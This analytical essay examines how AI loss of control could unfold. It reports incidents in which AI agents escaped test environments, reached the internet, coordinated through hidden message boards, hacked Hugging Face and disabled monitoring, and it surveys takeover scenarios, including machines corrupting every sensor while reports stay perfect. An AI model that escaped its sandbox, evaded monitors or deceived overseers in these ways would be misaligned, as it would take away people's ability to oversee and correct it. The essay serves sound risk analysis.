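In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its coding agent to do 80–90% of the work in several successful intrusions. The story made front pages, and Congress held a hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing, but the urgency was gone within weeks. Between December and February, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records. In April, Anthropic disclosed in a 244-page document that its model Claude Mythos Preview had broken out of its test environment, reached the internet and posted on public web pages without instructions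 to do so.

The hacking cases are poor tests of the no-warning premise because people directed them. The Mythos escape is a much better test because the model acted on its own initiative, and it drew little reaction. The essay attributes this largely to presentation, and suggests that the July incident drew attention partly because the companies themselves stressed that it mattered. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts had expected it would take a "Three Mile Island for AI" before the public forced politicians to act.

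OpenAI also missed signals before the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an agent left the first note for other agents on 12 May, in a service that supplied software packages to the isolated test machines. By late May, an internal team had seen an agent using the message board and others reaching the internet. OpenAI let the evaluation run, according to Constantin's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

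On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the package service. Security staff closed the hole they knew about, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. The evaluations then resumed. By 8 July the agents had found a new way to reach the internet and set up another message board, and on 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

This is a good small example of what Christiano feared. The engineers dealt competently with an outage, but their fix removed the most visible sign of a much larger problem. The leaders handling the outage didn't know what the agents had been using the service for. Even after the attack, OpenAI at first understood the incident mainly as a security problem, as it acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*.

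But the problem became visible when the fix failed within days and the agents went on to attack an outside company. The damage was small enough to repair. If the fix had worked for another year, people might have faced more capable agents without that experience.

### What people did about it

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It now monitors the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI calculated that its existing monitoring would have raised an alert more than a day before the breach if it had been running on those tests. The company also began training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible.

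After one incident raised the alarm, others came to light. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* describes how Anthropic searched its own records and found three similar incidents, and how Meta disclosed another in early August. There are probably more. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, quoted by the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), pointed out that companies face less pressure to disclose incidents that harm no outsiders, so the public may be seeing only "the tip of the iceberg".

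California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he considers the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed 27. If that is right, outsiders did not know about roughly two-thirds of the incidents they might have used to estimate the danger.

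Bonta's suit against OpenAI asks a judge to order changes to the company's practices. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That is a bad sign for hackability, because the other fixes depend on monitoring.

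### Did deployment slow?

AI development slowed a little at one company after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In late August, OpenAI said the large run was still on hold. But in the week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington pressing for a speedy rollout of the company's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model, on 3 September, 44 days after the disclosure. It said at the release that it had added an alignment check that a model must pass before the company uses it internally.

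Not all rivals followed OpenAI's pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that days before OpenAI announced it, Anthropic had insisted its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. This is the competitive pressure Martin and Clarke describe, although Anthropic's confidence might be justified.

OpenAI did hold back some of its work on Astra before the release. On 18 August it said that the model might have reached the level of cybersecurity skill that OpenAI's safety rules class as critical. Axios reported that many research projects involving Astra or cybersecurity would stay paused until they met a tougher security standard. A week later, OpenAI acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research.

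A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out that same month. Its release alone doesn't show whether it was better aligned or only better at passing the tests. Either way, the delay was short. If developers shelve each model that fails and release the next one that passes, there will be few public failures whether or not the underlying problem has gone away.

Taken literally, the no-warning premise already looks false. People have had a warning shot by Christiano's standard, one that was alarming but recoverable, and they have acted on it. His abrupt ending now requires a weaker version of the premise, in which people respond by controlling their AI systems more tightly but keep handing them more work. In that case, the outcome depends on how long the tighter control lasts.

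The US government's response has followed that pattern so far. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House task force on AI told the companies in October to report incidents and rogue behaviour. On 3 December, the White House published deadlines agreed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

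Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the labs' pledges to hire auditors are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor with full access to incident records could still do a lot of good by counting the near misses that companies don't publish.

None of the five commitments covers how much work the rest of society hands to these models, or whether people could take it back. In the city, the patrol planner would get a better inspector, but the dispatch office would stay closed. If the inspections work for ten years and then fail, residents will be less able to cope than they would be today.

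## Gradual stories with other endings

Between 2021 and 2026, Christiano and several other writers imagined a society that hands its work to AI systems, but their stories end very differently. In one, machines take over within moments. In others, people slowly die out, live on in comfort without any say, or peacefully hand the world to richer AIs. Delegation alone therefore doesn't produce an abrupt ending, so any story with a sudden break needs another cause.

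### Every sensor at once

In April 2021 Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. Outer alignment means that the training objective matches what developers want. The systems in this story all try to make the world look good to people, who judge it through cameras, accounts, audits and other reports. None of the systems begins with a hidden goal.

The story opens with a boom in which machine learning runs factories, warehouses and shipping, and then designs the factories and their robots. Investors fear missing out, and the American government fears falling behind China. Soon people can't judge a factory design or an investment plan on its merits, so they look at results, such as whether the money reaches their account.

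Then accidents start to happen. A financial adviser puts its clients into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city because they can corrupt its outgoing communications to make everything look fine. People fix these problems without much trouble, by penalising the adviser when a fraud comes to light later and by watching the city by satellite. The systems learn to avoid anything that will look bad next year as well as anything that looks bad today. When drones become able to steal, kidnap and extort without anyone tracing their owners, new rules and surveillance succeed in making the owners answerable, though nobody understands how.

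By this time the automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories, and chief executives get their talking points from AI assistants. People could still shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. People are also healthier and happier than before by every measure they have. Warnings stop being useful because a watchdog trained to find frightening stories always finds one, and people can no longer tell real warnings from bogus ones.

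Finally the systems for detecting problems fail completely, without any sign of this in the reports. Machines plant flaws in the sensors or destroy them too quickly for anyone to notice. They seize the data centres and replace the training data with images of endless perfect news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

The ending is sudden because of the earlier repairs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the city judges its patrol planner by 100 independent sensors, and that the planner would gain as much from corrupting all of them as it would lose if even one reported the attempt. It will try only if its chance of corrupting all 100 undetected is above 50%. If its chance with any one sensor is 90%, its chance with all 100 is about 1 in 38,000. At 99% per sensor the chance is 37%, and at 99.9% it is 90%. The planner therefore behaves perfectly until its chance per sensor reaches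 about 99.3%, and then it tries to corrupt them all. With 200 sensors, it would wait until about 99.7%. Its skill at deception may improve smoothly, but the city sees no small scandal beforehand.

The 2021 story depends mainly on the no-warning premise, in a stronger form than in Part II. In Part II, people happen to be good at stopping small failures. In the 2021 story, they train every system never to cause a failure that shows up in a report, so the remaining failures are the ones nobody can report. This training also gives the systems a common cause, since they all aim at the same reports. The story doesn't need the survival premise in its Part II form, because the planner takes over the city for the sake of the score its makers chose.

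In the 2019 discussion, Christiano gave a reason to expect this ending late, if at all. He wrote that most plausible ways of corrupting sensors go through stages with hints of corruption, which a weaker AI could recognise and penalise. The 100 sensors in the example are independent, however, and a planner that found one flaw common to all of them could act sooner.

He didn't present the 2021 story as his main forecast either. It assumed that alignment was harder than he expected, that society was more competent and that the outcome was worse, and he placed it at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. He could also imagine a messier course, with plenty of warning, in which AI systems commit widespread fraud and theft until the mechanisms for correcting them collapse. He guessed that the change from a "kind of weird" world to explosive growth would take between 3 and 30 years, and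 the story is set near the fast end. He thought people would have a better chance of solving the problems if they had much more time.

Systems with other motives would usually fail earlier. A system that cared only about the data entering its own training would need to seize just the machines it ran on. A system with an arbitrary hidden goal could leave the sensors alone, as long as people couldn't take back the resources it controlled.

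### The Production Web

Christiano published his story some months after writing it, when a similar one by the AI researcher Andrew Critch reminded him to. Critch's post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, appeared on 31 March 2021.

The story begins with software that helps managers make profitable decisions and soon does nearly all of their work. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated ones trade materials, property, construction and power with each other until, together, they need nothing from outside. Critch calls this network the production web. Its companies replace their remaining workers, with generous retirement packages, and sell people many goods at very low prices. They switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow for them, which leaves regulators with little to audit. American antitrust law doesn't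 help, because it is based on harm to consumers, who are doing very well.

People eventually realise that the companies' aims conflict with human survival. By then the facilities are well defended and supply people's basic needs, so nobody can stop them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which the machines don't need, dwindle until people can no longer survive.

This story involves no shock or conspiracy. Its ending depends on the recovery premise, and people pass the point of no recovery some time before they find out. Critch also wrote a version in which engineers lose their jobs before managers, and another in which banks automate and keep up. In the banking version, some governments consider a shutdown, but that would require a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

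Critch wanted to show that these details hardly matter. He compared the process to a group of people walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and if one wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. In the Production Web, the process is competition to produce, so replacing one badly behaved company would change little. Critch wanted institutions that reduce the competitive pressure to a tolerable level.

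Christiano disagreed about the cause. He saw companies that behave like this as central examples of the misaligned AI that alignment research is meant to prevent. One reader thought the dispute was really about how hard it is to check and correct a system. If a small team could do this in a few days, the AI would be only slightly misaligned, and people would be skipping the work because of competition. Constant vigilance might then keep the world safe. The reader took Christiano's sensor story as the counterexample, because people in it are vigilant and succeed for a while before everything fails.

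Critch also told a fast version, the "flash economy". After a breakthrough, several AI systems become superintelligent within months and divide the Earth and the space above it into cone-shaped sectors to avoid fighting. People enjoy a year of free housing and food, but by the second year they can no longer resist effectively. The systems pursue production as in the slow version, and the same resources run out. Control is lost faster only because Critch added a leap in ability that the slow version doesn't include.

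### Losing influence without a takeover

The AI systems in the Production Web have objectives that nobody would endorse on reflection. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose their influence even without a sudden jump in AI ability or any coordinated attempt to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. Part of the answer is that people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But these institutions also need people to function. About 60% of American national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. States need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think that this dependence keeps institutions roughly aligned with human interests, and that it is easy to overlook because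 nobody has ever seen it disappear.

In the city, wages might supply most of the tax revenue, so a mayor who let the clinics fall apart would soon have less to spend. Once machines do the work, the taxes come from the companies that own them, and she can neglect the clinics without losing revenue. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that depend on oil revenue, which tend to answer less to their citizens. The tendency has exceptions, such as Norway, which was a settled democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

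Their account of police and armies is almost the reverse of Christiano's image, in which machines ignore an order. Human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that knows this has to be careful. Automated forces that carry out every order remove that restraint. They may also predict protests and shut them down before the government feels any pressure. So people could lose control of the state through machines that obey, if the orders come from institutions that no longer need the public.

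Kulveit and colleagues argue that using the state to protect people from the economy, or culture to restrain the state, can shift the burden from one system to another. If the city taxes the machines and pays every resident an income, nobody starves, but residents who used to fund the city now depend on it. Companies that profit from automation can also use their money to change laws and attitudes. And if everyone believes that machines will soon do a job, fewer people train for it, as with the city's dispatchers, so the machines become necessary sooner.

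The result might be relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich while their share of decisions shrinks towards nothing. Or it might be absolute disempowerment, in which they can't meet basic needs, perhaps because machines outbid them for land and energy. Neither requires control to change hands on a particular day. This account assumes delegation, part of the recovery premise and a weak form of correlation, since the same incentives act on every institution. It doesn't require a shock or systems that hide their aims.

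That makes the slow decline easier to believe than a revolt, but the claim that it would be permanent needs more support. The decline would be permanent only if the reinforcing links between institutions outweighed everything people might do in response, possibly over decades.

### Small harms and a trigger

Gradual harm from AI could still end in a sudden collapse. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), by Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, contrasts "decisive" and "accumulative" risks. In a decisive risk, something like a superintelligence causes an abrupt catastrophe. In an accumulative one, smaller harms from AI weaken society over time until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

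She illustrates the accumulative route with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Convincing fakes have ruined public debate, surveillance has destroyed trust, and attackers use household devices to attack infrastructure. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Already unstable markets collapse, and people who have learned to distrust everything can't agree on a response. Riots break out, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and governments can no longer coordinate a recovery.

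This story is gradual but ends suddenly, and it involves no influence-seeking AI. The break comes from the recovery and spread premises. The story resembles the breakdown reading of a correlated automation failure much more than the joint defection reading. By Christiano's test it would be a different disaster, because no machines are left in charge afterwards.

However, the scenario doesn't quite demonstrate Kasirzadeh's theory that a society can become so fragile that a modest disturbance brings it down. A simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents is a large shock that might do terrible damage to a healthy society too. A better test would compare how a weakened city and a sound one handle the same ordinary storm. Threshold models predict that the storm can bring down only the weakened city, but the scenario gives no estimate of how much harm would have to build up first.

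Other researchers have not kept the endings separate. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control in almost the same terms as Kasirzadeh, with a critical event that triggers the catastrophe. But the accompanying flowchart follows a gradual disempowerment scenario, in which AI takes people's jobs until they can't afford to live, without any critical event. Someone preparing for a critical event would stock food and practise manual deliveries, which would do little for people who had become too poor to buy anything.

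### Getting rich within the law

Matthew Barnett of Mechanize, a startup that makes AI training environments, accepts much of the gradual story but doubts that it has to end badly. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (Barnett, 2025) questions the common assumption that preventing human disempowerment should be the main goal. In *Clarifying two uses of "alignment"*, he sets out the argument, familiar from the debate over Carlsmith's framework, that an AI could get rich lawfully instead of fighting. He adds that a takeover plot becomes more likely to leak with each recruit.

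He made this argument to the Gradual Disempowerment researchers in January 2025, in the comments under Kulveit's announcement of their paper. Europe's aristocrats lost most of their relative power during the industrial revolution, he wrote, yet many of them didn't become poorer and nearly everyone else gained. People could similarly live on land, shares and pensions, as retired people do now, while AIs did the work. He argued that the law would protect them, and that any single person is already helpless against everyone else combined but doesn't live in constant fear of them.

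Another commenter, Ian Turner, asked whether chimpanzees could have set up a legal system that kept people out of their habitat. He also asked whether AIs would end up owning everything if they earned better returns on their capital than people did.

Both men can be right about the money. Suppose people start with 90% of all capital and earn 5% a year, while AIs start with 10% and earn 10%, and everyone reinvests everything. AIs own half after about 47 years, by which time people's wealth has grown tenfold. After a century people own about 8%, though they are richer than ever on paper. Whether they live well depends on prices. If AIs had bid up the price of farmland a hundredfold by the time people's wealth had grown tenfold, people could not afford food. Kulveit and colleagues think relative disempowerment could become absolute in this way.

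Turner's question about the chimpanzees is harder for Barnett to answer. The law protects a weak person today because most of the powerful also benefit from having laws. It would keep protecting people if AIs needed the same laws to deal with each other and found it awkward to make an exception for humans. Barnett's peaceful ending depends on this. Past transfers of power between human groups are limited evidence for it, since the new elites were still people who needed the same food and air as everyone else.

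Peter Salib, a law professor, proposes to build such an arrangement on purpose. In his analysis, people and AIs without enforceable agreements would each do best by disabling the other, however damaging the fight. He would therefore give AIs the basic rights that companies have to make contracts, own property and sue. These rights would make many small deals possible, and each deal would give both sides something to lose. In the AXRP podcast episode *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), he discussed how this would reduce the risk of an attack on humanity, and whether it might lead to wars between AIs instead.

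That incentive can weaken. Suppose that trade with people is worth 2 a year to an AI and that seizing everything would be worth 10 once. If the AI expects trade to last eight years, trade is worth 16, so it does better by trading. As machines improve, people have less to offer and the yearly gain falls. Once it drops below 1.25, eight years of trade are worth less than 10, and the AI does better by attacking. A long and honest partnership could then end abruptly without any change in the AI's aims. The calculation assumes that an attack would succeed and that profit is the only reason to spare people, and Barnett would dispute both.

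In an earlier discussion, a reader had made another argument for a sudden change. Powerful AI should also speed up research on alignment, so misaligned AIs with an advantage over people might expect to lose it soon and would have to use it quickly. A peaceful deal that transferred so much power within a few years would be hard to arrange. Barnett agreed that this was a real problem and a stronger argument than the others he had been answering. He put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next 50 years at perhaps 10%.

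### Would people put up with it?

Most gradual stories depend on people being rather passive. Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that societies rarely undergo great technological change so passively. He criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for including feedback that worsens the decline but not feedback that would slow it.

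His historical cases include the Luddites (English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812) and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. He sees early versions of this resistance in the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, in hunger strikes against AI development, and in attempts to sabotage models by poisoning their training data. People displaced by AI may be better at organising than the Luddites were, because many will be skilled professionals. He imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", who depend on the AI industry for their living, facing a movement that wants to dismantle it.

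In this version of the gradual story, people cause the sudden ending. Jedlička calls it a social singularity, a break in society that comes from expecting transformative AI. It may happen before the AI exists, much as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail. The decline might follow the gradual accounts for years and then end in a revolt that seems to come from nowhere, because a calm crowd can be very close to a riot, as with Granovetter's rioters.

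Jedlička doesn't say which way such a break would go. A movement might stop AI development, or a government might crush the movement and entrench the arrangement for decades. He also admits that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, and expect automated policing to make it steadily harder. Timing could settle much of this disagreement, because a general strike can paralyse a city whose trucks still have drivers, but after the seventh year in the city with the automated deliveries, a strike by the remaining dispatchers would go unnoticed.

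He also doubts that one ending would cover the whole world, because the United States, China and the European Union have such different institutions. Carl Shulman had imagined a similar patchwork in 2019, in which AI systems take over the United States and China while Japan's AI systems and robot army remain under human control.

### Can a halfway state last?

Shulman mentioned the patchwork as an exception. In the discussion under *What failure looks like*, he argued that gradual states like the one in Part I generally would not last, and that the world would end up at one extreme or the other. If people had fairly well aligned AI, they would immediately use it to make better aligned AI and to undo damage such as manipulation by click-maximising feeds. If they had already lost the power to undo such damage, they would keep losing control until they had almost none over the future.

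Christiano had already conceded that Part I might be brief, and he thought a robot takeover might follow within about a year. He later wrote that misaligned power-seeking is the main way the problem in Part I gets "locked in". On that view, Part I is more the period before Part II than a separate ending, and a permanent loss of control needs the survival premise after all.

One reader questioned the hopeful half of Shulman's argument. If people ask a partly aligned system to solve alignment, it might aim at the wrong thing there too, so they would need to be able to check its solutions. But if they could do that, supervising AI would have been fairly easy from the start. The city's auditing system, which learned to please the council, is a small example of this problem.

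The argument is also more informative about where the world ends up than about how fast it gets there. Suppose that control is balanced evenly between people and machines, and that any gap from the balance doubles each year because whoever is ahead uses the advantage to get further ahead. A gap of one percentage point grows to the full 50 in under six years, and a gap of a tenth of a point takes about nine. In both cases, three-quarters of the movement happens in the last two years. To people living through it, this would look like a long stalemate followed by one side's sudden defeat, though the rule never changed. If the gap doubled every twenty years instead, the balance would be just as unstable, but either gap would take more than a century to reach 50 points.

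So Shulman's point makes a lasting Part I less likely without requiring a sudden collapse. It also conflicts with Gradual Disempowerment, in which Kulveit and colleagues say that methods for aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions are not sufficient, so people's influence might still shrink even if AI is well behaved. Shulman's optimistic branch assumes that people who have such AI would use it together to put things right.

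### What researchers expected

In August 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked 135 AI safety and governance researchers to imagine that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent loss, and to estimate how likely various causes were. Seventy-five replied, and the results appeared in June 2021 as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*.

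A breakdown of the answers from later that year gives these mean shares:

| Scenario | Mean share |
|---|---|
| Part I of *What failure looks like* | 18% |
| Part II of *What failure looks like* | 16% |
| A single hostile superintelligence | 16% |
| War and misuse together | 26% |
| Other | 25% |

The figure for war and misuse doesn't match the original write-up, which puts the mean for each of the five named scenarios between 15% and 18%, so those two together would total at least 30%. The best reading of the means is that no scenario was a clear favourite.

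The survey's definition of Part I excluded any case in which Part II or a superintelligence also occurred, so researchers were judging gradual loss as an ending in its own right. On average, they found it about as likely as the abrupt ending, but they disagreed widely. Each scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. Respondents' median confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, and 69% said they had become less inclined towards the superintelligence scenario since entering the field.

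These answers predate ChatGPT, the Gradual Disempowerment paper and the attack on Hugging Face, so they are poor evidence of what researchers think now. In a later and much larger AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers, the median respondent appeared to put the chance of human extinction from human-level AI at 5–10%, but that figure doesn't separate sudden endings from gradual ones.

The endings in the table all follow from the same kind of delegation, and the last column lists what each writer had to add to reach their ending.

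| Story | Ending | Speed | Cause | Extra assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part I (Christiano, 2019) | People prosper for a while and lose their say | Gradual, perhaps brief | Proxies drift away from goals | Repairs fail; power-seeking systems make the loss permanent |
| Part II (Christiano, 2019) | Influence-seeking systems stay in charge | Sudden | Joint defection or a cascade, probably in a crisis | Survival, no-warning, correlation and spread |
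| Sensor story (Christiano, 2021) | Death or total disempowerment, with perfect reports | Sudden | Systems make the reports look good | Repairs remove every visible failure; no country can stop alone |
| Production Web (Critch, 2021) | Extinction as resources run out | Slow, or faster after a leap in ability | Competition to produce | Companies need nothing from people and can defend themselves |
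| Accumulative risk (Kasirzadeh, 2024) | Collapse of civilisation | Slow decline, then sudden | Many smaller harms and a trigger | Harms build up faster than society recovers |
| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) | People lose influence and perhaps basic necessities | Slow | Institutions stop needing people | People fail to coordinate; losses reinforce each other |
| Peaceful transfer (Barnett, 2025) | AIs own most wealth and people live on their assets | Gradual | Trade and better returns on capital | Laws continue to bind AIs that are stronger than people |
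| Social singularity (Jedlička, 2026) | Open: people halt AI, or a failed revolt entrenches it | Sudden, perhaps after years of calm | People's reaction to AI | Resistance organises while it still has leverage |
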